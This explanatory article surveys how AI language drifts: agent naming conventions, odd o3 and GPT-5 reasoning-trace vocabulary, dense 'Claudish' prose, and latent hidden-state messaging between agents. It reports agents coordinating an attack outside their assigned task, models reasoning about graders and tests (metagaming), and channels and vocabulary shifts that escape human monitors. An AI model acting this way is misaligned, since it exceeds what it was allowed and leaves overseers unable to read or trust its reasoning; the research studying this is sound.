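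A low percentage wouldn't rule out drift, either, because the readers were judging whether they could follow a message. In Baronchelli's guessing game, Qwen agents gave "red" and "green" private meanings, and a message made of such words still looks readable. The Qwen town may have had little jargon and still have changed the meanings of some ordinary words.

### Why the words spread

Baronchelli and colleagues tracked newly coined names through 2.56 million messages from simulated worlds and from Moltbook. Most names stayed local, but a few came into wider use. About half of the names that agents adopted widely in Moltbook's first fortnight appeared again in April or later.

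Some names lasted because software depended on them. Agents in the simulated towns could build a tool and propose it to the town, and after a vote any agent could call the tool by name. They built 50 tools this way, and at least eight of a town's ten agents used 29 of them. A name like this is more stable than a metaphor, since changing it would break the tool. It may also be easier for outsiders to understand, because they can read the tool's code to see what it does.

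Agents may also adopt a word because they have just seen it. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026) studied 1,201 usernames that agents chose on a wiki without guidance. A typical name was "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The names contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Research" or "Scout", but only 256 different ones, and the eight most common made up nearly half of the total. If a fifth of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about a fifth of newcomers used it too. Earlier names had much less influence.

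A simple model reproduces this pattern. Each newcomer builds a name from three pieces. Each piece is new with probability ε and is otherwise copied from the last thirty names. The same model describes how fashions in human first names change.

Nothing in the model favours short or useful pieces, and the names that agents chose are not concise. Copying alone can therefore give a group a distinctive vocabulary, much like the natural drift 1a3orn describes. Copying may partly explain the popularity of "ledger remembers who". To show that a term spread because it was useful, a researcher would need to find that it spread faster than its share of recent messages predicts. Usernames are a special case, however, because nobody has to understand them. Copying can't easily explain why agents in one group come to use "red" for the same featureless object, since they have to connect the word with the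 object as well as repeat it.

A different objection to those results is that the game itself rewards agreement. The clearest case is the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs and each proposes a word. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses a version with two words and agents that remember their last five meetings. Both agents gain if their words match and lose a smaller amount if they don't. The scoring doesn't depend on agreement across the whole population.

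Even so, the scoring makes a convention likely. Suppose a match earns R, a mismatch costs P, and a share p of the population says the first word. Saying the first word then earns pR − (1 − p)P on average, and saying the second earns (1 − p)R − pP. The difference is

(2p − 1)(R + P),

which is positive whenever more than half the population says the first word. Every agent does best by joining the majority, so a small lead tends to grow. Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, make a similar criticism of current research on norms among language models. Much of it gives agents explicit stakes, and so cannot reveal what they would care about without them. Naming games do show that models can reach agreement from local meetings. They don't show that models would seek it unprompted, and they provide no evidence about brevity, because neither word costs more than the other.

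Anagnou and Salge also propose tests that help to separate a real convention from a shared habit. One is to run a system many times under similar conditions and see whether it settles on different outcomes. If copies of a model all say "red" because the model is biased towards that word, every group will end up with it. Baronchelli and colleagues' follow-up passes this test, since agents agreed far more often within a group than across groups. But even in the last 20 rounds, two members of a group differed more than a third of the time, so a reader who had learned the group's usual word for an object would still often be misled. The test can't be applied to Emergence's towns until someone runs them again.

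Groups can also develop preferences that their members lack. In 2015, Baronchelli and Damon Centola paired people to name a face and paid them when they chose the same name. In well-mixed groups, one name took over, although nobody could see the whole group's choices. When Baronchelli and other colleagues later tried a related game with language models, the groups also agreed on conventions, but some developed a collective bias that no individual model had shown. City St George's, a London university, reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help* that the results held for four models, and that a small committed minority could shift a whole group towards a new name. A developer who tests one agent alone may therefore fail to predict which words a group will use.

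### The message board

The agents in the Hugging Face incident had a practical reason to coordinate and were not part of a language experiment. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days investigating at OpenAI and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Baronchelli's summary, the agents developed conventions for identifying themselves, sharing files, addressing messages to particular agents and managing shared resources. When some agents impersonated others, a few began to sign their messages cryptographically.

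Much of the vocabulary consisted of English words in capitals. Agents used HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions that affected shared infrastructure, and STOP and "owner" also came to influence what agents did. One agent coined RESETWATCH in a message about a reset, and another then built a system of that name to record when their environment was reset. A person can guess roughly what these terms mean, but has to check what the agents did next to learn how much authority the terms carried, for example whether a VETO from one agent would stop another.

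Schmidt Sciences cites the incident as a prominent example of agents developing a language, and *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* describes it as the same process that GlossoGen produced in the laboratory. The terms that Baronchelli quotes don't support such a close comparison, because they are more like a work crew's signals than "@D8fB", and three investigators could describe the conventions after six days. The language helped the agents organise a serious attack, though Baronchelli stresses that it didn't cause the attack. Some agents recognised that the project was wrong and outside their assigned task, but joined because helping the group seemed useful.

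## Why do some models write reasoning that people cannot follow?

Only the model that writes a reasoning trace has to understand it, whereas the agents on the message board had to make themselves clear to other agents. Developers have also trained reasoning models at a far larger scale than Sullivan and Koller could in their experiment on school maths. If optimisation pressure can move a large model away from human language, the change is most likely to show in its reasoning traces.

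### What the odd traces look like

An early example is R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples to imitate. Its reasoning traces mixed languages, repeated themselves and sometimes turned into gibberish. To produce R1, DeepSeek added supervised fine-tuning on readable reasoning and a reward for keeping to one language. Meta had a similar problem with CWM, a model for writing code. Meta's researchers, quoted by a commenter on 1a3orn's typology, explain that gibberish usually lowers the reward, so it becomes rarer at first. It can increase later if some attempts that contain gibberish succeed and training reinforces them. This happened especially on software tasks that the model carried out as an agent.

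The strangest published traces come from OpenAI's o3. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (nostalgebraist, 2026) describes o3's typical trace on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, as odd but readable at first, and soon nonsense. On one question about a ring-shaped molecule, o3 wrote "But vantage illusions parted", then "Ok overshadow" and "Let's marinade". R1's trace for the same question was hesitant and repetitive, but was written in ordinary sentences about which atoms could go where.

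Such words are common in o3's traces. A paper on reducing scheming, by Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and others, compared the traces with ordinary web text and found that "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in the traces. The odd words were more frequent on GPQA than in tests of whether the model would scheme, which matches the figures for "marinade".

METR found some of the same vocabulary in GPT-5. In one excerpt, "Now overshadow" and "Now sedation" interrupt a plan for writing code, and stray punctuation replaces words. In a more typical excerpt, which is terse but clear, the model concludes that it is probably being tested on whether it refuses to help with hacking. Other traces contained long runs of dots, and nearly every block had exactly 16, so the number of dots probably carried no information.

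A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, mixed languages more than its predecessors. According to its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release), Apollo Research found that 0.55% of its reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in place of the English ones, so a reader who knew those languages could follow them. They were more frequent when the model was stuck in a repetitive loop.

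Shorthand is easier to explain, because training with a length penalty favours shorter reasoning. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with such a penalty, and the model's shorthand looks like the beginning of a code for saving tokens, although many of the abbreviations saved none. 1a3orn gave the model puzzles about the order of several events, each named after an animal. The traces began in nearly complete sentences, but later the model dropped verbs and even the spaces after commas. It shortened "Dog", which is one token, to "Dg", which is two. When 1a3orn restored the full words in a passage of 92 tokens, the count fell to 89.

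In one trace that 1a3orn quotes, the model switches to Chinese and writes a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when they type Chinese by its pronunciation. 1a3orn concludes that the models are imitating people's hurried notes from pretraining, not inventing a language. That is probably the best explanation for the abbreviations and the typing error. But dropping verbs saves tokens, so the length penalty may have made this human style of note-taking more frequent.

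### Six explanations

1a3orn lists six possible causes of strange traces, several of which could operate at once. They lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Source of the strange text | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Better language | A new code does the job better than English | Deleting it does a lot of harm; word frequencies follow the pattern of human languages |
| Accidental by-products | Training reinforces a stumble that happened during a successful attempt | Deleting it does little or no harm |
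| Context refresh | Filler helps the model drop a stale line of thought | It comes in large blocks; deleting it does some harm; models with tools need it less |
| Concealment | The model hides its reasoning from overseers | It is more common where an overseer is likely to read |
| Natural drift | Wording wanders because nothing holds it in place | Forcing the model back to English costs nothing |
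| Conflicting tendencies | Habits from different kinds of problem interfere | It appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

In one example of context refresh, o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", and then reasons clearly about what to answer. A person who is stuck can go for a walk, but a model without tools can only write more tokens. If a block of filler makes the model less likely to continue with a failing approach, attempts that contain filler will succeed more often, and training will reinforce the filler. Conflicting tendencies are more like the slips of a distracted person who puts the milk in the cupboard and the cereal in the fridge.

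Only the first explanation directly supports the argument that efficiency drives models away from English. Filler can be useful even if its words have no set meanings, since many other strings might clear the context just as well. Natural drift can happen even if the new wording is no better than English.

However, deleting the strange words does not reliably test whether they mean anything. Arun Jose, who was then finishing a study of the subject, pointed out in a comment on the typology that deletion also leaves the model with an unfamiliar kind of text, which could lower its accuracy even if the words meant nothing. Jose suspected the words were by-products that had become slightly useful, perhaps because each extra token gives the network another round of computation.

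Replacing the strange words with plain English of the same content would be more informative. If accuracy held up, the words might have had a meaning but would have had no advantage over English. The frequency test is weak because even random typing can come close to passing it.

nostalgebraist tried asking o3 itself. The request was to work out the meaning of a string of o3's own favourite words, beginning "marinade parted illusions overshadow". o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle, counted letters, looked for anagrams and tried shifting the alphabet. Then it fell into a loop and wrote the same 14-word string 14 times, without ever connecting the puzzle with its own habit. This makes it unlikely that the loops are sentences in a private language. Schoen objects that a model's attempt to explain text in a user's message says little about how it uses the same text in its own reasoning. That is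 a reasonable caution about single words, but it doesn't give the fourteenth repetition anything to do.

The six explanations may also apply at different times. 1a3orn imagines a strange word that begins as a by-product, survives because it happens to refresh the context, and eventually becomes part of an efficient way of reasoning. A trace from the end of training wouldn't show this history.

### Jose's study and the faulty server

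Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to measure how common the problem was outside OpenAI. R1 attempted 100 GPQA questions three times each, without the multiple-choice options. GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible ones. R1-Zero averaged 4.59, R1 4.30, and Qwen's reasoning model QwQ 3.78. Smaller models trained on R1's output averaged about 3.3. Jose also argued that the illegible passages were of some use to the models.

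These scores suggested that unreadable reasoning was normal for models with this kind of training. nostalgebraist, who had used R1 a great deal and found it readable, doubted the R1 result. R1 is an open-weight model, so many companies run it on their own servers, and a badly configured server can make any model produce something close to random tokens. One of Jose's examples begins "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts", which doesn't resemble o3's stock phrases.

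To check, nostalgebraist ran Jose's code again with a different company's server.

| Server for R1 | Average illegibility | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the new run) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 contained difficult chemical notation or repetitive explanations, and GPT-4o still rated them moderately legible. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, averaging 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Novita's copy of the model was both more accurate and more readable, so a fault in Targon's server very probably caused the gibberish.

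In a reply to nostalgebraist, Jose accepted that faulty set-ups had contaminated the results and that the paper did not properly support some of its claims. The grader had also given poor scores to some traces that were legible but hard to follow. Jose thought the Qwen results were less sensitive to the choice of server, but wasn't confident of that.

It is still unclear whether illegible reasoning is useful to the model. Jose had also generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correct answers. More legible attempts did better on some questions and worse on others. Jose notes that an illegible passage might help a model more than no passage, but less than a legible one. The efficiency argument holds only if illegible passages help more than legible ones, which neither the original study nor the new run shows.

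### Words that changed meaning before safety training

The best evidence for a change in meaning comes from o3's training. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed the model through part of its reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They studied "metagaming", in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the story of its task, much as a player in a tabletop game might use knowledge that their character wouldn't have.

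Metagaming became more common during this training. In alignment tests, for example, the share of traces containing a remark that this was an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning can't explain the increase, because metagaming also increased in a test where trace length hardly changed.

o3 also began to use the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" more often, after seldom using them early in training. They increasingly referred to some means of grading or oversight outside the story. According to OpenAI, the researchers had to read many traces by hand to notice this, whereas "disclaim" and "illusions" are easy to find by counting words. A monitor that checks only for strange vocabulary would therefore miss the change.

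"Redwood", short for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is a more striking case. METR observed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was being tested but wrongly attributed the test to Redwood or another outside group. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that this may not be a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for almost anything to do with safety or evaluation. In the five tests they examined, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". Its uses varied, but most related to deception, evaluation or alignment.

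Some of this may be a change of topic. If a model's reasoning mentions graders more often, "watchers" will refer to graders more often, even if the word's meaning hasn't changed. "Redwood" is harder to explain that way, because the name of one organisation now seems to stand for a whole field. Researchers could test for a change in meaning by showing people single sentences from traces early and late in training and asking what each word refers to. If people did worse on the later sentences, the meaning would have shifted in the sense that matters for oversight.

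Even experts disagree about what particular words mean. For example, o3 often writes "Myself" with a capital letter. Schoen thinks it frequently means the part of the model that writes the reasoning trace, as opposed to "ChatGPT", which gives the answer. nostalgebraist has found that most uses could be swapped with "I" or "we".

Schoen now thinks that most of the loops of repeated words came from OpenAI's safety training, which included SFT on the traces themselves. Schoen and colleagues got permission to release a few o3 traces from before that training, and strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer in them than in the finished model's traces. If so, the most famous examples of strange machine language came mainly from training on text, and reward for right answers played a smaller part. This doesn't conflict with Sullivan and Koller's theorem, because they proved only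 that drift under SFT has some limit.

Safety training can also change what a model leaves out of its trace. In one test, the share of traces with metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

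### Is o3 the rule or an exception?

In 2026, Schoen debated what all this means with 1a3orn and nostalgebraist on the forum LessWrong. Schoen argues that reinforcement learning on answers shifts meanings unless a developer prevents it, but doesn't expect every model to repeat nonsense or invent a new language. If a model's traces are in clear, friendly English, Schoen suspects that some part of its training acted on them.

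Anthropic's Claude models are the main example. According to the debaters, Anthropic directly trained the traces of models before Claude 4.5, and later models began by imitating traces from earlier ones. Schoen also notes that Claude's traces lack even the small omissions one would expect from a length penalty, such as "linter complaining" for "the linter is complaining".

nostalgebraist and 1a3orn regard o3 as the odd one out. nostalgebraist has read traces from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and several other model families, and found them all much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If o3's language were the natural result of training for answers, nostalgebraist would expect some other company to have reached it with a simple recipe and no concern for legibility. DeepSeek did roughly that with R1-Zero,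 whose traces nostalgebraist remembers as much more readable than o3's.

1a3orn adds that strange words in GPT-5's reasoning shouldn't count as a second piece of evidence, because OpenAI probably trained it partly on o3's traces. This is a guess, but it is plausible because both models often use "marinade" and "overshadow". 1a3orn had also suspected that researchers were publishing only the oddest one trace in a thousand, but dropped that suspicion after seeing how often the strange words occurred.

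Schoen's position is also hard to test, as nostalgebraist points out. If strange traces show what happens by default, and readable ones show that a developer must have intervened, then no trace could count against it. This complaint is fair as long as companies keep the details of their training secret. o3 also complicates the view that pressure on a trace makes it readable, since SFT on o3's traces seems to have made them less readable.

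The disagreement between nostalgebraist and Schoen is partly about terminology. When a model learns to write readable traces by imitation and they stay readable through reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist attributes this to a good starting point and Schoen attributes it to inherited pressure. Their views also differ on whether a good start would keep the language stable or only delay the drift if reinforcement learning went on for much longer with nothing else acting on the traces. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model from the same readable start, rewarding both only for their answers, and training one for much longer.

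*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a smaller controlled comparison. It trains a "senior" model alongside a weaker "junior" model whose parameters stay fixed. While the senior writes a trace, the junior can take over at the end of any word. If the junior can't continue the reasoning, the attempt is likely to fail, so training favours seniors that stay within the junior's language. A senior trained this way stayed closer to the junior's word choice than one trained with ordinary RLVR. The result fits Schoen's view that rewarding only answers allows word use to drift, and it suggests that a modest change to training can limit that drift. However, word counts can't show whether any meanings changed.

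Schoen argues convincingly that training for answers can change a model's vocabulary in ways a casual reader would miss. The gibberish in CWM shows that OpenAI isn't the only company to have had trouble. But more capable models have produced more readable traces, so o3 probably didn't need its unusual language to reason well. The three also agree more than their tone suggests. Schoen thinks companies could probably keep traces readable with little effort and little loss of performance, and mainly doubts that they will be disciplined enough to do it.

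### "Claudish" and other dense prose

Ordinary users have met a milder form of compression in models' answers. University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* describes "Claudish", a nickname for the English of Claude Code and other coding agents. Claudish uses technical expressions such as "gated on" and "load-bearing" to describe complicated relationships in few words. Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at Waterloo, built a translator for it after he kept noticing the same phrases. Many of them were already used in technical fields, and people who work with the agents soon learn them. Deng himself has started to describe things as "byte-identical".

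Chinese users have made similar complaints. Jay (2026), in *晕…这年头还有说人话的AI不*, describes opening Claude to check a night's coding work and reading that the ledger was "15/15 all green" and that a single leg had misfired. Some readers blamed translation, since English-speaking programmers may call one of two parallel paths a leg. The phrase was already jargon in English and became stranger in Chinese, though nobody had invented a code.

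Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, searched chats, coding sessions and essays from 14 models for features that make sentences hard for people to process. These include stacks of three or more nouns, verbs made from nouns ("calendar it"), and pairs of words that rarely occur together. To get a paraphrase of each sentence, they had software translate it into Japanese and back.

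Almost all of the nine most advanced models used more rare word pairs than the paraphrases did, and most used more noun-based verbs. Translation tends to flatten distinctive writing, so we would expect some difference for any author. But the older Llama models' writing changed little in translation, which suggests that the newer models write more densely. In the Olmo family, the effect grew from the base model to the instruction-following version, and was largest in the reasoning version.

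Clark and colleagues suspected that developers' pressure for short outputs was partly responsible, so they trained a language model under a length penalty. The model learned to do its task in fewer tokens by choosing the shorter of two equivalent phrasings, even where people would have chosen the longer one. It then favoured shorter forms in constructions that hadn't come up in training. This is more direct evidence for the efficiency argument than anything in the dispute over o3, but it comes from a single proof of concept, and what the model wrote was still compressed English.

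Developers may be able to reverse the trend. In the same study, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of 21 measures of difficulty. The marketing agency Graphite compared articles by models and people in *AI Tells* (2026), and also found that Opus 5.5's word choice was closer to human writing than Opus 5's. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) gives its divergence from the human articles as 0.052, compared with 0.064 for Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra moved the other way.

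Both studies examined finished answers, which can be clear even when the reasoning trace is muddled. Still, two of the most capable model families moved in opposite directions, which suggests that greater capability does not require less human prose.

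## Could agents stop exchanging words altogether?

Although o3's loops and Claudish look odd, they are still text. Agents can also skip text and pass one another the numbers their networks compute with, which researchers call latent communication. A log of such messages would contain no words. The argument for it starts from the claim that text can't carry everything a model has worked out by the time it writes.

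### How much can a token carry?

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token carries at most log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. It usually carries less, because some tokens are much more likely than others. Before choosing a token, the model computes a hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times the maximum for a token.

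The second figure measures storage, not usable information. If a sender only has to name one of the eight objects in the earlier coding example, its message carries at most three bits, whether it arrives as a word or as 4,096 numbers. A difference between two vectors adds usable information only if the sender produces it reliably and the receiver responds to it. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate that hidden states can be 377 times as efficient as text for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Allowing each of the 4,096 numbers three distinguishable values gives the same figure, so it reflects an assumption about what vectors can hold, not a measurement.

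A sender can always write more text, but Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of the field, describes how messages that have to be short may leave out doubts and alternatives. Suppose a model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 55% and "Wednesday" 45%. If it writes "Tuesday", the receiver can't tell that "Wednesday" was almost as likely. The model could write "probably Tuesday, possibly Wednesday", but each extra token takes another pass through the sender's network, and the receiver then has to process it.

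### What agents can send instead

The mildest change is to send a blend of words. A model's input layer turns each token w into a list of numbers, its embedding E(w). CIPHER, the method in *Let Models Speak Ciphers* (2023), skips the choice of a token and sends the average of all the embeddings, weighted by their probabilities:

e = Σ p(w) E(w).

In the example, the receiver would get 0.55 times the embedding of "Tuesday" plus 0.45 times that of "Wednesday". The blend enters at the first layer, where an ordinary embedding would, so models that share an embedding table need no extra training. CIPHER was designed for debates, in which each model receives the others' answers before giving its next one. After the last round, software converts each vector to the nearest token. The sender still produces its message one position at a time, so CIPHER doesn't remove the main delay.

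Hidden states contain more of the sender's intermediate work. *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a method that pauses the receiver at a middle layer, combines its hidden state with the sender's, and lets it continue. This requires no training, and the sender doesn't have to write anything. Interlat instead sends a whole sequence of hidden states and, according to *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026), trains an adapter on the receiver's side to make them usable.

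Most recent methods send key-value caches. For every token it processes, a transformer stores a key and a value at each layer. Later tokens use the key to judge whether the earlier token is relevant, and take information from the value if it is. A receiver that gets the sender's cache can continue as if it had processed the sender's text itself. Zou and colleagues' method, LatentMAS, works as follows:

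1. The first agent processes the question and its instructions.
2. Instead of writing, it feeds its last hidden state back in as its next input, up to 80 times. A fixed matrix, computed from the model's own embedding tables, converts each output into the form of an input.
3. Software puts the agent's cache, from every layer, in front of the next agent's cache.
4. The other agents do the same, and only the last one writes text.

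LatentMAS needs no training, but the agents have to be copies of one model. *KVComm* (Shi, Chiesa and colleagues, 2025) also works without training, provided both models come from the same base model. The sender reads a document and passes the cache from only some of its layers to a receiver that has a question about the document. A short calibration picks the layers to which the receiver pays most attention, with a preference for those near a chosen depth.

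*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) needs training because it connects different models. Both models process the same question, and a third network, the fuser, converts the sender's cache and adds the result to the receiver's, layer by layer. Only the fuser is trained, on 500,000 examples, while the two models stay fixed.

### Is it better than text?

Zou and colleagues tested a chain of four agents: a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver. Across nine benchmarks, the latent chain was on average 2.8% more accurate than the same chain using text. It produced 70.8% fewer output tokens and ran about four times as fast. The table shows some of the Qwen3-8B results, with time per run in seconds.

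| Benchmark | Single model | Text chain | Latent chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 81.1% (449 s) | 92.3% (1,739 s) | 93.8% (543 s) |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 91.0% (266 s) | 94.6% (2,059 s) | 94.4% (703 s) |
| MedQA (medicine) | 53.0% (476 s) | 75.0% (1,923 s) | 75.3% (928 s) |
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 50.0% (421 s) | 53.3% (2,808 s) | 56.7% (688 s) |

The saving in time is large, but the gains in accuracy over text are small. On AIME, the gain is one question out of 30. The text chain was also wordy, and nobody had trained it to be brief. With a mild length penalty like the one in *ExpThink*, text agents could probably save much of the same time.

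The single model may have been at a disadvantage too. Outputs were capped at 2,048 tokens on GSM8K and 4,096 on MedQA, and the single model averaged 1,280 and 2,098, so it probably hit the limit on some questions. *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Smieszek and Ge, 2026) reports a similar comparison using Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model, on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. The single model averaged 91.2%, and each chain averaged 90.5%. The latent chain was faster than the text chain but slower than the single model.

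Fu and colleagues report a larger gain over text, using very small models. The receiver was Qwen3-0.6B and the main sender was Qwen2.5-0.5B. These are the averages over four multiple-choice tests:

| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Receiver alone | 37.0% |
| Receiver alone, after further training | 41.5% |
| Text message from the sender | 42.6% |
| Fuser, with a copy of the receiver as sender | 46.4% |
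| Fuser, with the other model as sender | 48.0% |

A copy of the receiver contains no information that the receiver lacks, yet using one as the sender still produced 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the trained fuser and the extra computation, and only about 1.5 points from using a different model as the sender. The text set-up had no comparable training. Fusing the caches is faster because the sender doesn't have to write a message. On one of the tests, writing an average of 80 tokens took 1,312 milliseconds, whereas fusing the caches took 90 milliseconds.

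Shi and colleagues compared all three kinds of latent message on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require facts from several passages. The scores range from 0 to 1 and measure how closely the answers match the correct ones. Each column gives the scores for a pair of models with a common base.

| What the receiver gets | Llama 3B pair | Qwen 7B pair |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.23 | 0.13 |
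| Text message | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| CIPHER | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Hidden state (best of three versions) | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cache from 30% of layers | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Cache from 70% of layers | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| The document itself, as text | 0.73 | 0.53 |

*Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents* had reported improvements of up to 27% over text, using less than a quarter of the computation. Here, the method barely helped one pair of models and harmed the other. Shi and colleagues explain that combining the sender's hidden state with the receiver's damages the receiver's state for its last token, the state it relies on most. CIPHER did slightly better than text with one pair and much worse with the other.

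Sending most of the cache worked clearly better than sending a text message, but the text sender didn't know the question when it wrote its message, so it had to guess which facts would matter. The cache could keep them all. The receiver did best when it read the document itself.

Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, removed this handicap by giving the question to both kinds of sender. Three agents read different Wikipedia pages and reported to a fourth. The latent senders measured the attention from the question's tokens to each position in their text, and sent only the highest-scoring positions. With Qwen3-8B, sending a quarter of the positions gave 55.3% accuracy, compared with 40.7% for text, and reduced the median time from 612 seconds to 192.

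This is the fairest comparison with text, and the latent method still did better. But most of what it selects is source text, which the senders could transmit as ordinary tokens. It may have done better because it passed on the relevant passages while the text agents summarised them. Comparing it with a text agent that copied out the same passages would show how much is gained by sending numbers instead of words.

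### Does the receiver use the message?

A latent message could improve a score even if the receiver learned nothing from it, for example because the extra input changed how the receiver went about the problem. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested this by giving receivers the cache from a different question. If Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the value of having the right message is

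τ = E[Y | right cache] − E[Y | another question's cache].

Both caches come from the same sender and are equally well formed, so τ measures only the benefit of content about the question at hand.

They first gave the sender facts that the receiver couldn't know. Each example had four made-up entries, such as one linking "invyqqz" to the signal word "zevrlel". The receiver, which was Qwen3-8B in each case, had to say which of four names went with a given word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

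| Method | Right cache | Another question's cache |
|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% |
| KVComm, 11 of 36 layers | 32% | 23% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% |

LatentMAS passed on the facts perfectly. When it delivered the wrong cache, about 64% of the receiver's answers followed the facts in that cache, which is why the score fell below chance. Cache-to-Cache showed no sign of passing on the facts. This was a harsh test, though, because its fuser had learned from cases where both models saw the same input.

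On ordinary benchmarks, where every agent has the question, LatentMAS was almost as accurate with another question's cache as with the right one. Qwen3-8B scored 93.68% on GSM8K in both cases. Across seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the benefit of the right cache was reliably smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain over text that Zou and colleagues had reported. The cache still affected the receiver, because replacing it with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero. On MedQA, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

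Zhang and Emu found a larger effect on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems. With Qwen3-4B, the latent message raised accuracy by 15 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.33 points, so the relevant content accounted for the other 6.67. The exact figures are uncertain, because their samples were smaller than Cheng and colleagues' and the effects on GSM8K changed direction between two sizes of model. But content may well matter more on problems that the receiver can't easily solve alone.

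These tests also explain why a receiver can often work without most of the cache. In *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent the cache from a single layer, which reduced the data by a factor of 28 to 36. Accuracy was comparable to that of text agents and higher than when every layer was sent. But when Liao and colleagues dropped a tenth of the new positions, accuracy on one coding benchmark fell from 89% to 83%, while the other five scores changed by at most one point.

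### Why agents still write

Cache sharing usually requires the sender and receiver to be the same model, or close relatives, because the numbers have no meaning outside the network that produced them. Even between copies of one model, Jin, Kuang and colleagues' *Agent Primitives* (2026) has to re-encode each token's position before joining two caches, because the keys record where the token stood in its original text. Cheng and colleagues also found that Llama-3.2-3B couldn't use LatentMAS's messages at all.

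Different models need a trained translator, or fuser, between them. If each fuser works in one direction between two models, ten models would need 90 fusers, and a new version of any model could make 18 obsolete. A fuser also needs access to the internals of both models, which rules out most combinations of closed models from different companies. Those companies also have other reasons to keep to common protocols.

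Caches are also large. Rossi and colleagues put the cache of Qwen3-8B at 144 KiB per position. The three agents in their Wikipedia test read at least 120,000 tokens between them, so their full caches would exceed 16 GiB. In all 50 tasks, the full caches would have left the receiver too little room to answer. Sending only selected positions solves much of this problem but gives up some of the supposed advantage of sending everything.

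When a chain of agents gives a wrong answer, an engineer with text logs can look for the message where the error began. If the messages are latent, the engineer needs a separate tool to turn them into words. Zou and colleagues provide a "debug mode" for this, but its output is only useful if it matches what the receiver took from the message. Success at the task wouldn't establish that match, as Andreas and colleagues' hexagon example showed.

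No deployed product is publicly known to use agents that communicate this way. Companies do reuse stored caches to avoid processing the same text twice, but Liu distinguishes this from sending messages because its purpose is to save computation. The absence of a known product is weak evidence about what companies do internally. A developer that runs many copies of its own model already has compatible agents, full access to their internals and fast connections between them, so most of the obstacles are smaller for it.

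Engineers have to build the channel, so the pressure to save time and money affects design decisions as well as training. A fourfold gain in speed is a strong incentive to build it. A company can still decide not to, knowing how much speed it is giving up, whereas the meaning of "watchers" can shift without anyone noticing.

Training can change what agents send through a channel. LatentMAS adds no training, and Zou and colleagues found that its vectors stay in nearly the same region as the embeddings of ordinary text. A trained adapter's output need not stay that close to words. Fu and colleagues' fuser, for example, is trained only to make the receiver's answers more accurate, so nothing in its training favours messages that a person could translate.

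### The same shortcut inside one model

Many of these obstacles disappear when a model sends numbers to itself. Coconut, a method from 2024, feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, as the agents in LatentMAS do between messages. The model can then reason for many steps without writing any of them down. Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, do something more limited, passing a token's hidden state through the same layers several times before producing the next token.

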